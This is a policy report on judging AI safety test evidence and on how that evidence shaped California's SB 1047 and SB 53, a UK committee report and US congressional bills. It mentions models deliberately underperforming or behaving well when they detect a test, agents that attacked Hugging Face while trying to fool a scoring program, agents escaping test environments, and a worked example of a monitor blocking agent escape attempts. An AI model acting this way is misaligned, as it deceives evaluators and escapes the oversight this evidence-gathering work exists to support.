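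Clean results can still be useful evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a legislator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers to such prompts is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After 520 clean answers, the legislator should lower the chance of the higher rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44 per cent. A test can be large enough to check whether a model produces insults but much too small to check whether it helps with biological weapons.

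Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten but a safe one only once in ten. A single failure by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety, however high its usual success rate. A committee should therefore ask how the same attack performed against other models.

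### What the interval does not cover

A confidence interval measures only the uncertainty due to chance in one test. Lawmakers can rely on it only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions they care about.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of attempts. At the top end, AISI's estimates of how long models can work on cyber tasks depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. A different six might have given a higher or lower estimate. A model's failure on a task can also mislead. The earlier Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network leading to that equipment. AISI was right not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

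Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. AISI gave each attempt on the simulated network up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. It allowed only 2.5 million tokens and used simple supporting software when estimating task length, so that it could compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. An attacker with more money might get much further than the models did in these tests.

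A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scoring program. More trials won't fix this, because if a model detects the test and behaves well throughout, 3,000 clean trials may provide little more evidence than the first one.

Finally, the real world may be harder or easier than the test. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI rightly limited its claim to what it had tested, concluding only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

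### Matching the evidence to the law

A wide interval may be precise enough for one law but not for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each credible reading of the evidence. In AISI's test, a model completed a simulated takeover of a network in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. A bill requiring developers to notify the government when a model completes such a takeover would make sense across that range, since the model has already done it three times. But if a bill banned the release of models that succeed more than half the time, ten attempts would be too few to determine whether the ban applied.

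The same paper would set the standard of evidence by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what alternatives exist. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty that turns out to be pointless, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Lawmakers might therefore reasonably require less evidence to delay a model's release for download than to ban it permanently.

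Setting the standard before anyone sees the results also helps. Bommasani's group recommends rules that specify in advance which evidence should lead to which response. People who disagree about when AI will be able to attack a defended network could still agree on what should happen if it can. A developer would then find it harder to dismiss a worrying result by raising the standard afterwards.

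European officials face the question of how strong a safety claim must be under the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate serious risks. EU law also requires the burden to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with a test that needs few resources and moving to a more demanding one if the result is worrying or unclear. Its example of a first test is HonestCyberEval, which gives a model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to find flaws on its own. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so it calls for a harder test.

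Requiring the harder tests only for models that pass a cheap one would save small developers a lot of money. But a model that deliberately underperforms on the cheap test could avoid the harder ones. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving the harder tests to a random sample of models that failed the cheap one.

### What a usable submission contains

Officials want technical detail. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Legislators have less time than regulators, so the detail has to be easy to find.

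| Part | What the committee needs |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that a further test could contradict |
| Model version | Name and date, and whether the safeguards were on |
| Method | Tasks, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rule |
| Access | What the developer provided, refused or could remove from the report |
| Result | Successes and attempts, with an interval |
| Funding | Who paid, including in free computing or model use |
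| What would change the conclusion | A result that would make the author withdraw the claim |
| Clause | The part of the bill that the result affects, and how |

The version of the model tested matters because, as AISI points out, abilities can jump between versions of the same model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a useful standard for test methods: the data should be representative, others should be able to repeat the procedure, and the tests should cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

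Suppose an invented testing company sends this to a committee:

> Independent testing shows that Company A's monitor reliably prevents its AI agents from escaping. Extensive trials found no failures. The bill should therefore exempt monitored tests from incident reporting.

Members cannot tell how many trials there were, who paid for them or what "reliably" means. A better version would be:

> In 300 trials, Company A's monitor stopped every attempt by its Model 4 agents to reach the internet from a closed test. We tested the version of 3 August 2026, with the monitor on. We told the agents to escape by 12 methods and ran 25 trials of each, counting any outside connection as a failure. Company A let us run the agents but did not show us its logs from real use. If the trials were independent, they rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true uncertainty is greater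 because we repeated each method and did not test methods that agents invent for themselves. Company A paid us $60,000 and could remove secrets from our report, but it could not change our findings. We would withdraw our claim if the monitor missed more than three escapes in 100 new trials. Our result does not support clause 8, which would exempt monitored tests from reporting, because a company that ran 10,000 such tests a week could have 100 escapes without contradicting it.

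Reporting the same data properly reverses the recommendation. The admission about repeated methods also matters, because if the monitor either always stops a given method or always misses it, the 300 trials give the committee no more information than 12 would. The highest failure rate consistent with the result then rises from 1 to 22 per cent of methods.

### How a committee can check a claim

Written questions are the easiest check, and the most useful question may be how many times the company ran the test. A safeguard that fails 5 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 trials without a failure. If the company runs the 50-trial test ten times, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one result with no failures to show the committee. Members should ask for the results of every run, including those on earlier versions, and ask why the company stopped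 testing when it did.

Committee staff can also compare the claim with public evidence. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was so dangerous that the company began a programme costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought this was an exaggeration, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation, responded by gathering all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's abilities. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports the sceptics' comparison but does not show that both models are harmless.

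Rival witnesses can find a weakness that committee members would miss. They are most useful when they discuss the same result, because otherwise each may bring different research. Tran and colleagues cite a study of congressional committees and think tanks which found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers they cited were cited by both political sides. A chair could send the developer's submission to a critic a week before the hearing and ask which assumption matters most. The developer could then answer that point in front of the critic. If both agree on a further test that would settle the matter, the committee can ask for that test next.

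To check a company's summary, the committee needs the raw results, including the outcome of each attempt, the prompts, the scoring rule and the transcripts. A summary can be accurate and still depend on a generous scorer, such as one that counts a partly harmful answer as a refusal. A specialist adviser could pick 50 transcripts at random, score them without seeing the company's scores and compare the two sets of scores. This might take a few days, and the committee could keep dangerous material confidential. Transcripts also allowed Wijk and colleagues to correct OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

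Replication by a third party is the best check on a claim that a law will depend on. The third party needs the same model version, so the committee should ask the developer to keep it available. The committee should also agree with both sides beforehand on the number of attempts and on what result would contradict the claim. If a model's true success rate is 30 per cent, a second set of ten attempts will produce exactly three successes only about 27 per cent of the time, so one success or five would not show that the first tester was wrong.

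An exact repeat will also reproduce any flaw in the original test. If the first test had no active defenders, repeating it can confirm the result but can't show whether the model could attack a bank. The third party should spend part of its budget on a different test of the same claim. AISI plans to do something similar by adding active defences to its simulated networks.

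## What safety evidence has changed in AI laws

Legislators can accept a well-tested claim and still not act on it, because they also have to think about voters, party leaders and lobbyists. When a law does pass after evidence is presented, something else may have caused it. The best proof of influence is a legislator naming a letter or report as the reason for a change. A law that merely resembles earlier advice is much weaker proof, since its drafters may have had the same idea independently.

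### California's first bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to test these models for risks such as mass casualties, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down the models they controlled. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

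In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the Assembly offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company did not want the state to penalise developers before harm occurred or to create a new agency to oversee them. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the law should hold companies responsible for results.

The Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill on 15 August. The amendments dropped the new agency and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic's letter was mainly an argument about enforcement, based on its experience of running its own safety policy, and its influence did not come from new evidence about what a model could do.

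Letters to Governor Gavin Newsom and to Wiener followed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI's Jason Kwon opposed the bill and said Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, criticised the company's position. In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers urged Newsom to sign the bill.

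Researchers were also divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm universities and open-source developers, and a group of University of California academics also opposed it. Much of the dispute was about how the bill would affect research, which could not be settled by testing models.

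Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. These objections fit poorly with SB 53, the law he signed in 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Its duties were much lighter than those in the vetoed bill, which probably mattered more to him than which models the law covered.

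### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom said Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley would help lead a group of experts advising him on frontier AI. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who had called for evidence-based AI policy the year before, was one of the report's lead writers.

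After vetoing the bill, the governor appointed one of its critics to the group. The group still recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and it supported outside assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It cited safety assessments published by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that dangerous capabilities were increasing. In this case, evidence that companies had volunteered helped make the argument for a law.

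| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Publish a redacted safety plan | Disclose more about safety practices and tests | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
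| Outside checks | Annual audit | Encourage outside assessments and protect researchers who test models | No audit |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation to ban release | No ban on release |

The strongest evidence of the group's influence is that Wiener added the transparency and incident-reporting rules about three weeks after its report appeared and said he was following its recommendations. The act's opening findings also name the group. But Wiener had already put both ideas in SB 1047, so the group probably gave him a way to revive them that Newsom could accept. The whistleblower protections cannot be credited to the group, because they were in SB 53 before it published its first draft in March 2025.

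Legislators also ignored some of the advice. The report was sceptical of using company size to decide which developers to cover, but SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. Developers benefited from the removal of the audit requirement, but the timing does not show that any of them caused it.

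OpenAI's influence on SB 53 is just as uncertain. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to let developers meet state requirements by following federal or European ones. The final act allows California's emergency services office to accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. OpenAI may have influenced this provision, but legislators had their own reasons to avoid making companies report twice.

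### The House of Commons report on AI safety

The BIST Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November 2026, four weeks after it questioned former employees, developers and officials. It published the report on 18 November. UK Parliament cited whistleblowers' testimony and safety experts' resignations as reasons for opening the committee's long-term inquiry.

The ten gaps the committee found in Britain's safeguards closely match the evidence it heard, as the table shows. The descriptions of the evidence and proposals draw mainly on an account by the Society for Computers & Law.

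| Gap | Related evidence | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable risk | Companies use different safety thresholds | Ministers set limits, with technical advice from AISI |
| No legal right of access to models | AISI relies on voluntary cooperation | Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification | Companies judge their own systems | A regulator can require outside checks of safety claims |
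| Weak controls on training and internal use | Agents escaped from test environments | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
| No required safety evidence before release | Developers promised not to release unsafe models, but nobody else has to agree | Independently scrutinised assessments, repeated after major changes |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Reporting arrangements are fragmented | Developers report incidents and near misses |
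| No power to stop a model | Britain's system is voluntary | The regulator can delay, ban or suspend a model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can reliably recall a widely copied model | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Unclear liability | The human rights committee found that developers pass liability to their customers | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Weak whistleblower protection | Contracts and lost pay discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels for disclosures |

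The report's footnotes are more direct evidence of whom the committee believed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites four passages of testimony for its central warning, that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks. The passages are numbered among the first 23 questions of the October hearing, when the former employees were apparently giving evidence. The committee cites the opening session of an earlier inquiry for its claim that Britain could export AI testing services. UK Parliament's transcript lists the academics Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall as the witnesses at that session.

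Some of the most alarming evidence came from sources other than the witnesses. The committee took its statement that hostile groups were interested in using AI for biological weapons from a speech that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave on the day of the hearing.

The committee wants ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator separate from AISI. Developers of systems designated as high-risk would have to provide evidence for their safety claims. This would give Parliament much more to examine than the companies' promises not to release unsafe models.

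The government's reply is due in January 2027. In the autumn, the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, so ministers may resist giving a regulator the power to suspend models.

Andy Burnham came closest to answering the committee on 30 November, when he called for an international agreement on incident reporting and independent checks, matching two of the committee's recommendations. But 10 Downing Street attributed his concern to recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and did not mention the committee. Burnham offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluations, while the committee wants a law requiring them. The committee had also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards in Britain.

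### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill and a new regulator two months earlier, based on quite different evidence. Its witnesses described sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good cause. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including legal duties for both developers and organisations that use their systems.

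The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the privacy problems AI causes were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee still concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. It could reasonably disagree, because the regulator was talking about privacy while the committee was also looking at discrimination and people's ability to get a remedy.

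The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The committee's report includes very powerful AI systems among the things a new law could prohibit, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that proposal came from witnesses and how much from Sobel. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that he accused ministers of taking a wait-and-see approach to a fast-moving industry.

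Earlier committees had made similar requests. In February 2024 a Lords committee dismissed fears of human extinction as exaggerated but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Later that year the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to legislate. It was worried that AISI could not get access to some models before release, Computer Weekly reported. More than two years later the BIST Committee was still asking for a legal right of access. A committee can therefore identify a problem early and correctly without getting a law to fix it.

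### Bills before Congress

The main House bill began before the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, it would give the government's AI testing centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year in funding for three years. Congress's own AI task force, which Obernolte co-led, had recommended a permanent centre, so official advice clearly influenced the draft, though some of that advice was Obernolte's own.

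He and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer. When she presented the June draft, Trahan had said that AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day", without citing a particular test or incident. The act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models and, as introduced, would give officials broad powers to write detailed rules.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might proceed with her November rewrite without Obernolte. Besides expanding incident reporting, the new version would make developers disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI systems. It would override state laws only where those laws are weaker. In September, developers had published figures on the automation of their research, and the summer's incidents had shown how little they were required to report. Both probably encouraged her changes, but she may also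 have expected a stricter bill to do better under a Democratic majority.

The competing draft that Anthropic showed congressional offices would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models and to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would examine each developer periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

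Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California's laws, including SB 53, which is good evidence that California's wording has reached Washington. But if the draft also copies SB 53's definition of an incident, it might not cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

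thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes posts in which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compared the two bills. He thought Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information and employed them continuously, but gave officials almost no power to write rules and made an emergency shutdown harder.

Anthropic has reason to distrust shutdown powers because in June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledges that a president could misuse such powers against a disfavoured company. thezvi argues that Anthropic was protecting its business at the expense of safety, partly because the draft would override important state laws, but both explanations can be true.

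John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, worked with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar to write a separate draft on catastrophic risks, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November.

Campaigners have been more specific than Trahan was about why Congress should act. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits and binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Kokotajlo and Alex Turner also signed the letter, three weeks before they testified in New York. They were both supplying evidence and lobbying for a law, so it is difficult to credit any change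 in the law to one activity and not the other.

### What the new majority can do

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose the idea because they would lose part of their jurisdiction.

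Democrats in Congress have not agreed on an AI bill. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some members also want developers to keep a way to shut down their systems in an emergency. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

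Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome delaying tactics, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Incident reporting probably has a better chance of passing than a power to stop models, because OpenAI and many Republicans could accept it.

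### How researchers measure influence

The simplest method is to count how many of a committee's recommendations the government accepts. For *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted around 40 per cent of recommendations and carried out a similar share. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded.

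These figures are encouraging, but a committee can raise its score by asking for things ministers already plan to do. For example, the BIST Committee asked the government to publish its objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. If ministers publish them, that will count as an accepted recommendation, even though they might have done so anyway. A law giving a new regulator power to stop models would be far better evidence of the committee's effect.

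Counting can also miss influence. Russell and Benton's interviews suggested that officials sometimes changed policy because they expected a committee to question them about it. In *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), Russell and Daniel Gover traced more than 4,000 amendments to 12 government bills and found that many of the ministers' own amendments were concessions to earlier demands from other members. Wiener's 2024 amendments would also look like his own work if he hadn't named Anthropic.

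Other researchers study whom legislators listen to. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of about 755,000 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and found that partisan considerations affected whom committees invited. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found that documents from Democratic-led committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-led ones. The change of majority may therefore bring more AI research into committee reports, but members can also cite research to support decisions they have already made.

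In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly chose which members of a state legislature received briefings on particular bills. Members were more likely to co-sponsor a bill after a briefing on it. Because the briefings were assigned at random, the members' existing opinions cannot explain the difference. This supports the advice to brief legislators and their staff early. The result may not carry over to frontier AI, where the same members also receive rival briefings and face well-funded lobbying.

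### Incidents, voters and lobbyists

The most obvious rival explanation for new AI laws is that accidents frighten legislators into acting, though it is only partly a rival because incident reports are also safety evidence. It fits well with the timing of the October 2026 hearings and of the BIST Committee's report, whose summary mentions agents escaping from tests. It does not explain the first draft of the House bill or SB 53, which California passed ten months before the Hugging Face break-in.

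Public opinion is moving in the same direction. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Legislators respond to such information. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) sent randomly chosen legislators the results of a survey of their districts, and those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But a committee cannot use a poll about the speed of AI to decide whether developers should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days.

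Elections help to decide which proposals get a vote. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, although worries about electricity bills may have mattered more to them than worries about escaped AI agents. The new majority will choose the committee chairs and the bills that committees consider. It planned its AI oversight before its committees took any evidence in the new Congress.

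Lobbying best explains why provisions are removed from AI bills. Companies opposed the strictest parts of SB 1047, and SB 53 omits its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its audits. Anthropic's letter is the clearest documented case of this lobbying, but the company also helped keep a weakened bill under consideration by saying that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Researchers who count only the clauses a company gets removed would miss this support.

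Safety evidence seems to have most effect on the details of a law when someone with the power to pass it already wants one. In California, the working group reported to the governor, who had asked for its advice, and a senator had a bill ready to amend. In Britain, two parliamentary committees raised the need for safety tests or new laws in 2024, but ministers still had no frontier AI bill at the end of 2026, which suggests that evidence alone is not enough to produce a law.
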